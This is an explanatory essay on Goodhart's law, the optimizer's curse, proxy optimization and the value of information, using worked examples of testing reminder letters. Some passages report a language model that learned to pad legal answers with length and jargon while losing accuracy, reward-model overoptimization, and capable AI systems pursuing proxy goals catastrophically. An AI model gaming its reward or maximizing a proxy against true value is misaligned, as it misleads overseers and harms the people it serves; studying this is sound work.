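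One commenter objected that this may achieve little, because the chooser can move to another option with a very high score whose noise is unrelated to the first option's. According to another reply, nobody can do much with a single bit. With the hundred letters and independent noise, learning that the winner is worse than the current letter would lead the service to adopt the runner-up. The knowledge is more useful as evidence against the model. With τ = σ = 1, the winner is worse than an average letter only about one time in a hundred, so a service that expects this to happen should doubt that its noise is normal and independent.

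We also can't tell when to stop optimizing a proxy just from knowing that it will fail. In another commenter's example, the true value is x + 2y and the score is x, with x + y limited to 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, raising x to 10 uses spare resources and increases the true value from 22 to 30. Raising x further takes resources from y, and the true value falls to 20 by the time x = 20 and y = 0. If there had been no spare resources at the start, even the first step would have lowered the true value.

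In a second post, Armstrong argues that maximizing one proxy is sometimes the best policy. Suppose a robot can go left or right, and only time spent on one side has value. The probability is 50.1% for the left and 49.9% for the right, and the robot cannot learn which side it is. It should go left and stay there, because dividing its time between the sides would waste turns moving between them. Someone who favoured the right would agree to this policy if they didn't know in advance which side would turn out more probable.

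Small changes to the example change the answer. If another square is worth 0.7 when the left has value and 0.5 when the right does, its expected value is 0.60 per turn and the robot should go there. If each side is worth slightly less the longer the robot has spent there, the robot should keep returning to both. Armstrong concludes that we fear proxies because we know such things about our values and have left them out. The fear should fade if the chooser averages over all the accounts of value she thinks possible, puts them on a common scale, includes any diminishing returns, and gives the right account a fair probability. He considers the last condition, which includes Demski's realizability assumption, the hardest to ensure.

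Demski doubted that even a fair probability is enough. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the right account has probability p. An option worth 0 on the right account and 1 on all the others has an expected value of 1 − p, so it beats an option with the opposite values when p is below one half. Armstrong replied that this assumes value is roughly linear in resources. If the right account includes steep losses whenever something essential is missing, the chooser will usually avoid them. Demski added that plausible accounts should largely agree because they all have to fit the same evidence, but he didn't think this was quite enough. By the end, they agreed that such knowledge reduces the problem, but not on whether it can remove it.

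## Fourth view: past some point, pushing the score higher makes the outcome worse

In the fourth view, an option's expected true value falls as its score rises past some point, so someone who always takes the highest score eventually does worse by searching more options. The first view held that a higher score is never a worse sign than a lower one from an equally noisy trial, but in the fourth view this is true only up to that point. The fall can come from heavy-tailed noise alone, from limits on what is possible, or from people responding to the score.

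### One bad trial in a hundred

Suppose the letters' true values have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. In 99% of trials the noise has variance 1, as before. In the other 1% the noise has variance 100, perhaps because a clinic mixed up its records. The service can't tell which trials these are.

If a trial was sound, a score of u has a posterior mean of u/2. If it was faulty, the posterior mean is only u/101. Let q be the probability that the trial was faulty, given its score. Then

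E[V|U = u] = (1 − q) · u/2 + q · u/101.

Bayes' rule gives q. Scores are normally distributed with variance 2 in sound trials and 101 in faulty ones, so the odds that a trial with score u was faulty are 1 to 99 multiplied by the ratio of the faulty density to the sound density at u.

| Score | Chance that the trial was faulty | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 1.48 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.87 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 |
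| 6 | 91% | 0.34 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.08 |

A letter that scores 4 is a much better choice than one that scores 8. A sound trial produces a score of 8 or more only about once in 130 million trials, so an 8 almost certainly comes from a faulty trial, which reveals very little about the letter. Correction changes the choice here even though all the letters have the same prior and the same noise distribution, because the first view's ranking result required log-concave noise and this noise is not log-concave.

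The next table shows what happens as the service tests more letters. The figures are averages under this model, calculated by numerical integration.

| Letters tested | True value, choosing the highest score | True value, choosing the highest posterior mean | Best letter's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 1.34 | 1.53 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 1.67 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 1.88 | 3.24 |
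| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.90 | 3.85 |

A service that adopts the highest-scoring letter does best when it tries about fifty. With a thousand, about ten trials are faulty, and one of them produces the highest score 96% of the time.

A service that adopts the letter with the highest posterior mean never loses by testing more letters, since it could always ignore the extra ones. But the posterior mean peaks at 1.90, for a score of about 4.3, and no other score below about 190 matches it, so the service can't expect to find a letter worth more than 1.90 however many it tests. With normal noise of variance 1, by contrast, testing ten thousand letters gave a winner worth 2.72.

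To make this correction, the service has to know how often trials fail and how badly. The doubts raised under the third view are especially serious here, because a hundred past trials contain only one faulty trial on average. Knowing the overall variance of the noise, 1.99, isn't enough, because a service that assumed normal noise with that variance would multiply every score by about a third and adopt the letter with the highest score.

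A small search gives little warning. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, consider two scores that are equally good guides except among the top fraction δ of options. If someone picks the highest of N options, the average results under the two scores differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^N

of the range of true values. If the fault affects only the top thousandth of scores, the difference is at most 1% of the range with ten options, but it can reach 63% with a thousand.

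### When the true value falls back to average

In the example above, even a faulty trial has normal noise, so the posterior mean eventually rises again. A score of 300 would have a posterior mean of about 3. With some kinds of noise, the posterior mean does not rise again after it falls.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this for a chooser who accepts every option with a score of at least t. The theorem assumes that the true value V and the noise X are independent and that V has a finite mean. It also has two conditions on the tails. The noise must be subexponential, which means that when two independent draws have a very large total, it is almost always because one of them is very large. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > t)/P(X > t) tends to 2. And the true values must have a much lighter tail than the noise, so that for some power p greater than 1,

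t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0.

Then, as the threshold t rises, E[V | V + X ≥ t] tends to E[V], so the accepted options end up no better on average than options picked at random.

The proof applies Bayes' rule to the condition V + X ≥ t, which multiplies the prior density at each true value v by P(X ≥ t − v) and rescales. This factor hardly varies across ordinary values of v, because a heavy tail is nearly flat far out. Suppose the noise follows a power law, with P(X ≥ x) falling as x⁻³, and the threshold is 100. An option worth 2 then passes only 1.06 times as often as an option worth 0. With standard normal noise, it would pass about 10⁸⁶ times as often. Under the power law, therefore, ordinary true values keep almost the same proportions as in the prior.

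The rest of the proof shows that extreme true values don't move the average. Very low values matter little because V has a finite mean and a low value makes passing less likely. An option worth about t would add a lot to the average, so the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Options that pass because V and X are both fairly large are rare, since the noise is subexponential.

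The same post proves a converse. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for normal noise, and true values have a finite mean but no upper limit, then the expected true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Independence also limits the harm. An option with noise x passes only if V ≥ t − x, and this condition can't lower the average of V. Since this holds for every x, the accepted options are never worse on average than random ones. The outcome gets worse only compared with a more moderate search.

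### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies the same model through the correlation between score and true value among the options that pass. It calls the law weak when this correlation falls to zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong when it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. The table gives the paper's main results for independent noise.

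| True values | Noise | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero and true value levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Correlation falls very slowly towards zero while true value keeps rising |
| Uniform | Power law | Correlation turns negative and true value falls back to average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Correlation approaches 1 |
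| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Correlation turns negative |

The first row is easy to derive. Let true values be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the noise have density λe^(−λx) for positive x. For any score u above 1, the posterior density at v is proportional to e^(−λ(u − v)), which is e^(−λu) · e^(λv). The part containing u is the same for every v, so it disappears when the density is rescaled. Every score above 1 therefore has the same posterior mean,

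e^λ/(e^λ − 1) − 1/λ.

If the noise varies as much as the true values do, λ is √12 and the posterior mean levels off at 0.74.

Gui and colleagues extend this to other noise. Suppose true values have an upper limit, and let λ be the slope that minus the logarithm of the noise density approaches far out in the tail. As the score rises, the posterior mean tends to

E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

For normal noise, the slope grows without limit, and the posterior mean approaches the highest possible true value. For Laplace noise, the slope is constant, so the posterior mean levels off between the prior mean, E[V], and that highest value. For power-law noise, the slope tends to zero, and the posterior mean approaches E[V].

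The correlation in the strong form is negative because an option with a low true value needs more noise to reach the threshold, and power-law noise that exceeds a large amount does so, on average, by a fixed fraction of that amount. So among the options that pass, the worst tend to overshoot the threshold the most and get the highest scores.

The paper draws a rule of thumb from the case where the true values are uniform and the noise follows a power law. Under this rule, nobody should select fewer than the top 49% of options when the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, or fewer than the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99. These figures use a variance of 1 for the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but its variance is 1/12. With the correct variance and the power law the paper plots, the average true value of the selected options peaks at about the top 10% and the top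 3.5%, respectively. The rule also doesn't hold for other distributions. In the paper's example where the true values also follow a power law, being more selective lowers the average true value only past about the top one in four million.

### One large overestimate

The theorems above need a probability distribution. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on regret that holds for any set of scores and true values. With b the truly best option and w the one with the highest score,

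V_b − V_w ≤ min [(V_b − V_i) + (V_i − U_i)] + max (U_i − V_i),

where the minimum and maximum run over all options i. In the first bracket V_i cancels, leaving V_b − U_i, which is smallest for the option with the highest score. The bound therefore says that regret is at most V_b − U_w plus the largest overestimate. This follows from the identity given earlier, by which regret is exactly V_b − U_w plus the overestimate of w. The two are equal when the chosen option is the most overestimated one.

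The longer form shows that overestimates and underestimates have different effects. The first part is small if at least one good option has a score that isn't much too low, but the second is small only if no option has a score that is much too high. If the service scores ninety-nine letters ten points too low and the best letter correctly, it still picks the best letter. But if it scores ninety-nine letters correctly and a useless one ten points too high, it may well adopt the useless one. Testing more letters gives more chances for such an error.

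Buckman and colleagues study programs that learn what to do from a fixed set of records. They argue that in most real tasks bad plans greatly outnumber good ones and the records contain little information about most plans, so a program that chooses by its estimates alone will probably pick a bad plan that it has overestimated. Their remedy, pessimism, is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing. For the two letters of the second view, subtracting two standard deviations of noise gives 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so a pessimist adopts B, the same choice as Bayesian correction but made without a prior. Pessimism can't fix the example of the faulty trials, because all the trials look alike, so the service would subtract the same allowance from every score and the order would stay the same.

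### Noise that depends on the true value

If the noise depends on the true value, selecting the highest score can be worse than choosing at random, even when the noise is normal. Suppose half of all letters are worth 1 and half are worth −1, and trial scores have zero-mean normal noise with standard deviation 1 for good letters and 2 for bad ones. The posterior mean is 0.58 at a score of 2 and 0.33 at a score of 3, but it falls to −0.33 at 4 and −0.89 at 5, both worse than the average letter's 0. A score of 5 is more likely to come from a bad letter because a good letter needs noise four standard deviations above zero to reach it, while a bad one needs only three.

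Gui and colleagues prove the general result for true values in a limited range. If the noise is normal and its variance depends on the true value, then as the score rises, the posterior mean approaches whichever true value has the noisiest scores. A longer search is therefore dangerous if the worst options also have the noisiest scores.

The outcome can be even worse if there is no limit to how bad an option can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a case where the noise has mean 0 and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is thicker for worse options. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted options falls without limit. Nobody could detect this problem by comparing the noise's variance across true values.

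### Limits on what is possible

A higher score can also mean a worse outcome because no option has both a very high score and a high true value. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal kind of failure includes such cases. For example, let the score U and the true value V each be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, but suppose that only points inside a circle of radius √n, where U² + V² < n, can exist. The highest possible scores are close to √n, and there V must be close to 0.

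When n = 25, the boundary hardly matters at low scores, and the expected true value is about 0.8 times the score. The expected true value peaks at about 2.7, when the score is about 3.7. It then falls to 2.0 at a score of 4.5 and 0.9 at 4.9, and reaches 0 at the edge of the circle, where the score is 5.

How soon this matters depends on how people search. Someone who draws options at random would need well over a hundred million to have a good chance of seeing a score above 4.5. Someone who can design an option to have the highest possible score goes straight to the boundary. She would get little warning from past options, because almost none were near it. Using Bayesian correction, she would aim for a score of about 3.7, but only if her prior included the boundary.

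In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a more general version of the problem, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. A state of the world has several features, such as how much happiness and beauty it contains. True value depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Increasing any feature uses limited resources, and no feature can fall below a fixed minimum.

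In this model, maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out down to its minimum. If one were above its minimum, someone could raise the proxy further by lowering that feature and using the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts. A university department that maximizes its number of publications will eventually put no effort into making them original.

Whether maximizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, true value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither can be negative, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True value is highest when x and y are both 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts at x = y = 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts at x = y = 2. The second person would do better to stop at x = 4, which she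 can reach without lowering y, for a total of 6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to show that harm must eventually occur, using a technical assumption called compactness. Neth objects that this assumption implies harm only if the minimum levels are low enough, and that it excludes any true value with a lower limit. Neth replaces it with two conditions that are easier to judge.

- Minimal Balance: every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one feature that the proxy leaves out. Maximizing the proxy then can't give the best outcome.
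- Actual Balance: some feature that the proxy leaves out is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then leaves us worse off than we are now.

The example meets the stronger condition, Actual Balance, from x = y = 3 but not from x = y = 2. Neth finds the condition plausible in general, because the world already contains a fair amount of many things we value but can't measure. The argument concerns only where maximization ends, not how soon the harm begins. Neth's most practical remedy is to stop when things get worse. This requires the chooser to notice whether true value is rising or falling, which is much easier than measuring that value.

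### Scores that people change

People who benefit from a high score may change the score itself. Suppose the health service rewards the clinic with the best attendance. Patients keep 80% of their appointments at one clinic and 70% at another. Staff at the second clinic start recording half of their missed appointments as cancellations, which the service doesn't count. For every 100 appointments, they now report 70 kept out of 85, or 82%, and win the reward.

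An error that all the clinics shared would not change their ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the effect of an error depends on how it relates to the behaviour that the score rewards. Here the clinics with the most missed appointments have the most to gain by hiding them. The service can't learn how to correct for this from records made before the reward, because staff then had no reason to misreport. It would have to predict how people will respond.

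Something similar happens when a training process adjusts a program to raise a score. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model that was rewarded for its answers to legal questions. After training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On 320 new questions, the trained model missed 141 that it had answered correctly before training, and correctly answered only 4 that it had previously missed.

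A choice can also change the true value it was meant to serve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates a program that recommends items to a user whose tastes gradually shift towards what the program has shown. The designers test 100,000 settings of the program, but the test underestimates how easily the user's tastes shift. The test results correlate at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. If the noise were normal, the setting with the best test result would be about 80% as far above average as the best setting. In the simulation, it gives a satisfaction of 986, while the best setting gives 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it shows that a high correlation across ordinary options can guarantee little about the top one.

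### How many bits a safe objective needs

Perhaps a designer could avoid this by putting enough information into the score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum for how much information that would take. In their model, a designer gives an AI system some information about the true objective, which assigns every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The system forms a proxy objective from this information. It has an exact model of what each possible plan would lead to, and carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

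They compare two ways of acting without information. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and leave the world much as it was. An extremely capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to suit that goal, which is probably far worse. Let b be the average true value in the second case plus half its standard deviation. Let s be a safety threshold between b and the value of acting at random. Performance below s counts as catastrophic.

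Finally, take any particular outcome and ask how likely a capable system would be to bring it about if it tried, averaging over the environments it might face. Let p be the highest such probability for any outcome, which they call attainability. If the system's expected performance is at least s, then

I(true objective; proxy) ≥ (1/p) · [s · log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))].

They explain the formula with a simple case. Each outcome is safe with probability b, independently of the others. The outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in enough of the groups. Raising the chance of this in one group from b to s takes at least the number of bits in the square brackets. Since knowing about one group gives no information about another, the designer has to supply that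 many bits for every group.

With p = 10⁻⁶, s = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the term in square brackets is 2.33 bits, so the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. Lowering b to one in a million raises the bound only to about 1.1 megabytes. Lowering p to 10⁻¹² instead multiplies the original bound by a million, to about 290 gigabytes. The conclusion that a safe objective needs an impractical amount of information therefore depends on attainability being far below one in a million.

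Marklund and colleagues think it is. In their example, an outcome is the entire future history of a software system, including every request and log entry, and any particular history is extremely unlikely to be attainable. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. But the quantity in square brackets is the number of bits needed to find a safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the number needed to describe it completely. With s = 0.5, that quantity would reach a terabyte only if b were about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

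The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent and that the true objective is independent of what is attainable. The first assumption is very strong, because it means you can't infer anything about a blackout from learning that a nearly identical one is bad. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of a whole cell.

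How much this helps depends on how the outcomes in a cell are related. If they are all attainable in exactly the same environments, as Marklund and colleagues suppose, a cell is no easier to attain than one outcome and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If instead each cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability 10⁻⁶ independently of the others, at least one is attainable 63% of the time and the bound falls to less than 4 bits. Real outcomes are probably somewhere between these extremes, but the theorem doesn't determine where.

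A third theorem shows that even a little information can be useful if the system optimizes less. The system maximizes the proxy but is penalized for departing from a default mix of plans, each as good as any it could choose without information. The weight λ on the proxy relative to this penalty measures optimization pressure. If some of these default plans would actually turn out better than others, then for any limit on the information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some value of λ together give a better result than acting without information.

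The reason is that when λ is close to zero, the gain in true value is approximately

λ · Cov(U, V),

where the covariance is taken across the default plans. The first small push therefore helps whenever the proxy is positively correlated with true value among those plans. The theorem says that a good amount of pressure exists, but not how to find it.

### Searching against learned scores

Researchers have measured the effect of optimisation pressure on reward models, which are programs that learn from comparisons between answers to score the output of a language model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one fixed reward model in place of human judges and optimised against a proxy for it. The fixed model's score first rose and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in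 training on medical questions, where the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. But when Gui and colleagues had reward models pick the best of up to 32 answers, in 65 combinations of task and reward model, declines were rare and occurred only in writing computer code. With so few answers per question, the tests could hardly have detected a fault confined to the top thousandth of scores. In a separate test on mathematics problems with up to 256 answers, they found one clear decline, in a reward model that saw the answers without the questions. It did best when it picked from only four answers, and by 256 the share of correct picks had fallen by six percentage points. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for extreme errors in reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They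 warn that future reward sources may have heavy tails, which are common in many real-world settings.

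## How much better an outcome a given amount of information can buy

The health service cannot calculate its way past the limits of its trial results, but it can run more trials. Whether they are worth the money depends on how much better a letter they would lead it to choose. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out this idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). For a chooser who could see data D before picking an option, the value of information is

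E[max E[V_i|D]] − max E[V_i],

where each maximum runs over the options i. The first term is what she gets on average if she sees the data and picks the highest posterior mean. The second is what she gets if she picks the highest prior mean without looking.

For an ideal chooser, the value of the data is never negative. Let j be the option she would pick without the data. She can still pick j whatever the data are, so the highest posterior mean is at least E[V_j|D], whose average over all possible data is E[V_j]. The value is zero when no possible result would change her choice.

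Suppose the service has a standard letter worth 0 and is considering one new wording, whose value has a prior standard deviation of 1. A trial with noise variance 1 provides half a bit of information about that value. If the service expects the new letter to be worth 0 too, the trial is worth 0.28 points of attendance, compared with 0.40 for a trial without noise. The noisy trial is worth 0.10 if the service expects the new letter to be half a point worse than the standard one, and 0.03 if the expected gap is one point. The trial provides half a bit in all three cases, but it is worth most when the service expects the two letters to do equally well.

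A chooser with a wrong model can get a worse outcome by using extra information, as the service did in the third view when it misjudged the noise in letter B's trial.

### A ceiling on the gain

Although the number of bits doesn't determine the value of information, it does limit it. Suppose every outcome is worth between 0 and 1, and a signal contains I nats about the options' true values. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) Then the signal can raise the best expected outcome by at most

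√(I/2).

To prove this, take one particular signal, and let i be the option the chooser picks after seeing it. Write q for the distribution of the true values before the signal and p for the distribution after it. Let μ be the option's mean under q, let g be the amount by which the signal raises that mean, and let K be the average of ln(p/q) under p. The logarithm is concave, so for any positive number λ,

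ln E_q[e^(λ(V_i − μ))] ≥ E_p[λ(V_i − μ) − ln(p/q)] = λg − K.

The left side is also at most λ²/8, because it and its slope are both zero at λ = 0, and its second derivative, which is always the variance of some quantity between 0 and 1, never exceeds ¼. So λg − K ≤ λ²/8. Setting λ = 4g gives 2g² ≤ K, or g ≤ √(K/2).

The average of K over all possible signals is the mutual information I. Because the square root is concave, the average of g is at most √(I/2). The best option without the signal is worth at least μ, so the chooser's gain is also at most √(I/2).

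Guessing the result of a fair coin flip is a simple way to check the ceiling. If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, learning the result beforehand raises the average score from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. The result carries one bit of information, or 0.69 nats, which puts the ceiling on the gain at 0.59. The table adds a weaker hint about the coin, the two medical tests discussed earlier (with a cure worth 1) and a guess at a whole number from 1 to 1,024.

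| Decision and signal | Bits | Gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, result known | 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Coin, hint that is right 60% of the time | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Choice of drug, blood test | 0.31 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| Choice of drug, scan | 0.66 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Number from 1 to 1,024, odd or even | 1 | 0.001 | 0.59 |

The gain from the weak hint almost reaches the ceiling. The ceiling rises with the square root of the information, so the ceiling for a hundredth of a bit is a tenth of the ceiling for one bit. The gains in the last two rows fall far short of the ceiling. The scan never changes which drug the doctor should give, and learning that the number is odd only raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512. Above 2.9 bits, the ceiling exceeds 1 and no longer limits anything.

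### Information about the truth and information about the noise

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a more general inequality and apply it to the optimizer's curse. An analyst computes many estimates from one dataset and reports one of them. If each estimate has normal noise with standard deviation σ, the reported one is too high on average by at most

σ√(2J),

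where J is the mutual information, in nats, between the analyst's choice and the estimates, whose true values are fixed. They call J information usage, and it measures how much the noise influences the choice. For outcomes between 0 and 1, which behave at worst like a normal quantity with σ = ½, the formula becomes √(J/2). The noise must not be heavy-tailed.

The inequality therefore limits both the benefit of selection and the bias it causes. If the choice depends on the true values, the outcome improves, and if it depends on the noise, the forecast is too high. In the example of a hundred letters with τ = σ = 1, the winner's true value and its noise each average 1.77. By the formula, the winner's identity must contain at least 2.3 bits about the true values and at least 2.3 about the noise. The hundred scores together contain 50 bits about the true values, but most of those bits are about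 the losing letters and don't affect the outcome.

An analyst can also select without bias. In an example from Russo and Zou, a biologist measures many markers and reports the average of the one that varies most. With normal data, a sample's average is independent of its variance, so J is zero and the reported average is unbiased. Large real differences between the options also reduce J, because the same option is then selected almost regardless of the noise.

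Another way to reduce J is to choose partly at random, favouring high estimates without always taking the highest. In a simulation where the analyst had to pick 100 effects from 1,000 real ones among 100,000 null ones, this method reduced the bias considerably. But when the real effects were moderate, it found fewer of them than picking the 100 highest estimates did. Randomness weakens the influence of both the noise and the truth on the choice, so an analyst who only wants a better forecast would do better to correct the estimate.

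### More options or more measurements

Suppose the service has tested a hundred letters once each, with τ = σ = 1, and has money for a hundred more trials. The winner's average value is ρ · τ · m(n), which is 1.77 so far. Testing every letter a second time raises the accuracy ρ from 0.71 to 0.82 and the winner's average value to 2.05. Testing a hundred new letters instead raises m(n) from 2.51 to 2.75 and the winner's average value to 1.94, so retesting is the better use of the money in this case.

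The table compares four ways to divide 200 trials at three noise levels. The second column gives the total information about all the letters when the noise standard deviation is 1.

| Plan | Total bits (σ = 1) | Winner's value, σ = 0.5 | Winner's value, σ = 1 | Winner's value, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 letters, once each | 100 | 2.46 | 1.94 | 1.23 |
| 100 letters, twice each | 79 | 2.36 | 2.05 | 1.45 |
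| 50 letters, four times each | 58 | 2.18 | 2.01 | 1.59 |
| 20 letters, ten times each | 35 | 1.84 | 1.78 | 1.58 |

The service should test as many letters as it can when trials are accurate, and fewer letters more thoroughly when they are noisy. When σ = 1, testing 200 letters once each gathers the most information, 100 bits, but it isn't the best plan because it spreads those bits over many letters and the service can adopt only one.

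### Retesting the top scorers

The service can do better by planning the second round after seeing the results of the first. A letter that scored 0 has a posterior mean of 0, and a second trial is very unlikely to make it the winner, so the trial has almost no value.

Suppose the service tests a hundred letters once and retests only those that scored above 1.81, about ten on average. It then picks the letter with the highest posterior mean given the scores from both rounds.

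| Plan | Average number of trials | Winner's value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 letters, once each | 100 | 1.77 |
| Same, then one more trial for each top scorer | 110 | 2.03 |
| 100 letters, twice each | 200 | 2.05 |
| 100 letters once, then ten more trials for each top scorer | 200 | 2.33 |

Ten well-chosen retests achieve nearly as much as a hundred indiscriminate ones. If the service uses all 200 trials but concentrates the second hundred on the top scorers, average regret relative to the best of the hundred letters, which is worth 2.51, falls from 0.73 to 0.18. Some regret remains partly because the best letter sometimes scores below 1.81 in the first round and is not retested.

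Retesting would also help with the faulty trials in the fourth view. If one trial in a hundred is faulty and the faults are independent, a letter that scored 8 because of mixed-up records will usually get an ordinary score the next time. Retesting doesn't help if the cause of the fault also affects the retest.

### What a second signal adds

A second trial adds less than the first because the two overlap. By the chain rule, the second signal contributes I(V;U₂|U₁), the information it adds for someone who already has the first. This can be much smaller or much larger than the information in the second signal alone.

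With τ = σ = 1, each trial alone provides 0.5 bits, but a second independent trial adds only 0.29. If the noise in the two trials has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they took place in the same clinics, the second adds 0.11 bits. At a correlation of 0.9, it adds 0.02. Testing a hundred letters twice yields a winner worth 2.05 if the trials are independent, 1.90 if their noise has a correlation of 0.5, and 1.80 if the correlation is 0.9. A signal can correlate strongly with the true values and still not be worth adding. If the noise is identical in both trials, the second trial's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the true values but add no information to the first.

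The opposite can happen too. The standard letter's January result contained no information about letter A by itself, but it became useful once the service had A's January score.

### A signal that tracked generalisation but did not pick the best model

Researchers who train machine-learning models for biology usually train many versions and pick the one with the lowest validation loss, which is the average error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They then use that version on new kinds of molecules or proteins, where a different one may be the best. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested whether some property of the trained network could serve as a second signal to guide the choice when validation fails, as people had hoped.

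Their main candidate was an activity score, based on how strongly a network's internal units respond to the training examples. A mathematical bound links a related quantity to the curvature of the loss in the network's last layer, and many researchers associate low curvature with good performance on new data. A rule using the score selects networks with low activity.

The experiment had eight conditions, covering two properties of drug-like molecules, two protein tasks and the response of cancer cells to drugs. The team ran 20 or 30 replications of each condition, each time training 48 small neural networks that differed in size, learning rate and other settings. They then applied every selection rule to the same 48 networks and compared the errors of the chosen networks on the deployment data, the new kind of data.

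On the molecular tasks, validation ranked the networks fairly well. Its rank correlation with deployment loss was between 0.44 and 0.77. The correlation was only 0.19 for drug response, 0.01 for the protein task Amylase and −0.10 for another protein task, Hydrophobic Core. If the activity score could replace missing information, it should have helped most on these last three tasks.

The table shows the four conditions in the team's main planned analysis. Each entry counts the replications in which the rule did better than, worse than or the same as validation alone. The combined rule ranks the networks on both measures and picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks.

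| Condition | Activity score alone | Combined rule | Combined rule, without inactive networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, new molecular structures | 12 / 5 / 3 | 11 / 2 / 7 | 10 / 1 / 9 |
| Caco2 permeability, new molecular structures | 11 / 7 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 10 | 7 / 3 / 10 |
| Amylase | 20 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 2 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 10 |
| Hydrophobic Core | 12 / 18 / 0 | 5 / 22 / 3 | 5 / 20 / 5 |

The activity score alone had a statistically significant advantage only on Amylase, and that advantage was misleading. In the typical network selected with the score there, 99.8% of the units were inactive and the output was almost the same for every protein. Predicting the average happened to give a low error on the new data, but it is useless for deciding which protein is better. When the team excluded such networks afterwards, the advantage was no longer significant.

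The combined rule significantly improved results on three conditions and worsened them on Hydrophobic Core, where validation was weakest. With inactive networks excluded, only the improvement on lipophilicity and the harm on Hydrophobic Core remained significant. The median error on Hydrophobic Core was then 22.9 for validation alone, 23.5 for the combined rule and 23.0 for a random pick. The best network in each pool had a median error of 20.6, so there was plenty of room for a better choice.

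Yet the activity score did contain information. On the molecular tasks it correlated modestly, at about 0.16 to 0.35, with the generalisation gap (deployment loss minus training loss), even after the team controlled for the network's design and learning rate. But deployment loss also depends on training loss. Suppose one network has a training loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.3, and another has a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1. A perfect measure of the gap would favour the second network, although the first has the lower deployment loss, 0.4 against 0.6.

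The proof that information never has negative value is about an ideal chooser, so the harm on Hydrophobic Core does not contradict it. On this task the activity score's correlation with the gap was −0.30, so choosing low scores was the wrong rule because they tended to come with larger gaps. An ideal chooser who knew this would have reversed the rule or given the score less weight. But learning the sign of the correlation requires data from the new setting, which people don't have when they must choose.

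Nagarsekar and colleagues also used search programs to look for good settings step by step. Extending the search from 8 to 48 networks improved the deployed model where validation ranked networks well, but not on Hydrophobic Core. They tested only a few ways of combining the signals, on small networks of a simple type, and do not claim that such signals are useless in general. They recommend reporting how well validation rankings carry over to the new setting and comparing any new signal with validation and simple baselines.

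### How many bits of optimisation one observed bit can unlock

So far the gain has been an improvement in value, but some writers measure success in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to use the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of doing at least as well by default. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, achieving the second-best counts as two bits of optimisation, because the probability of doing at least that well is one quarter.

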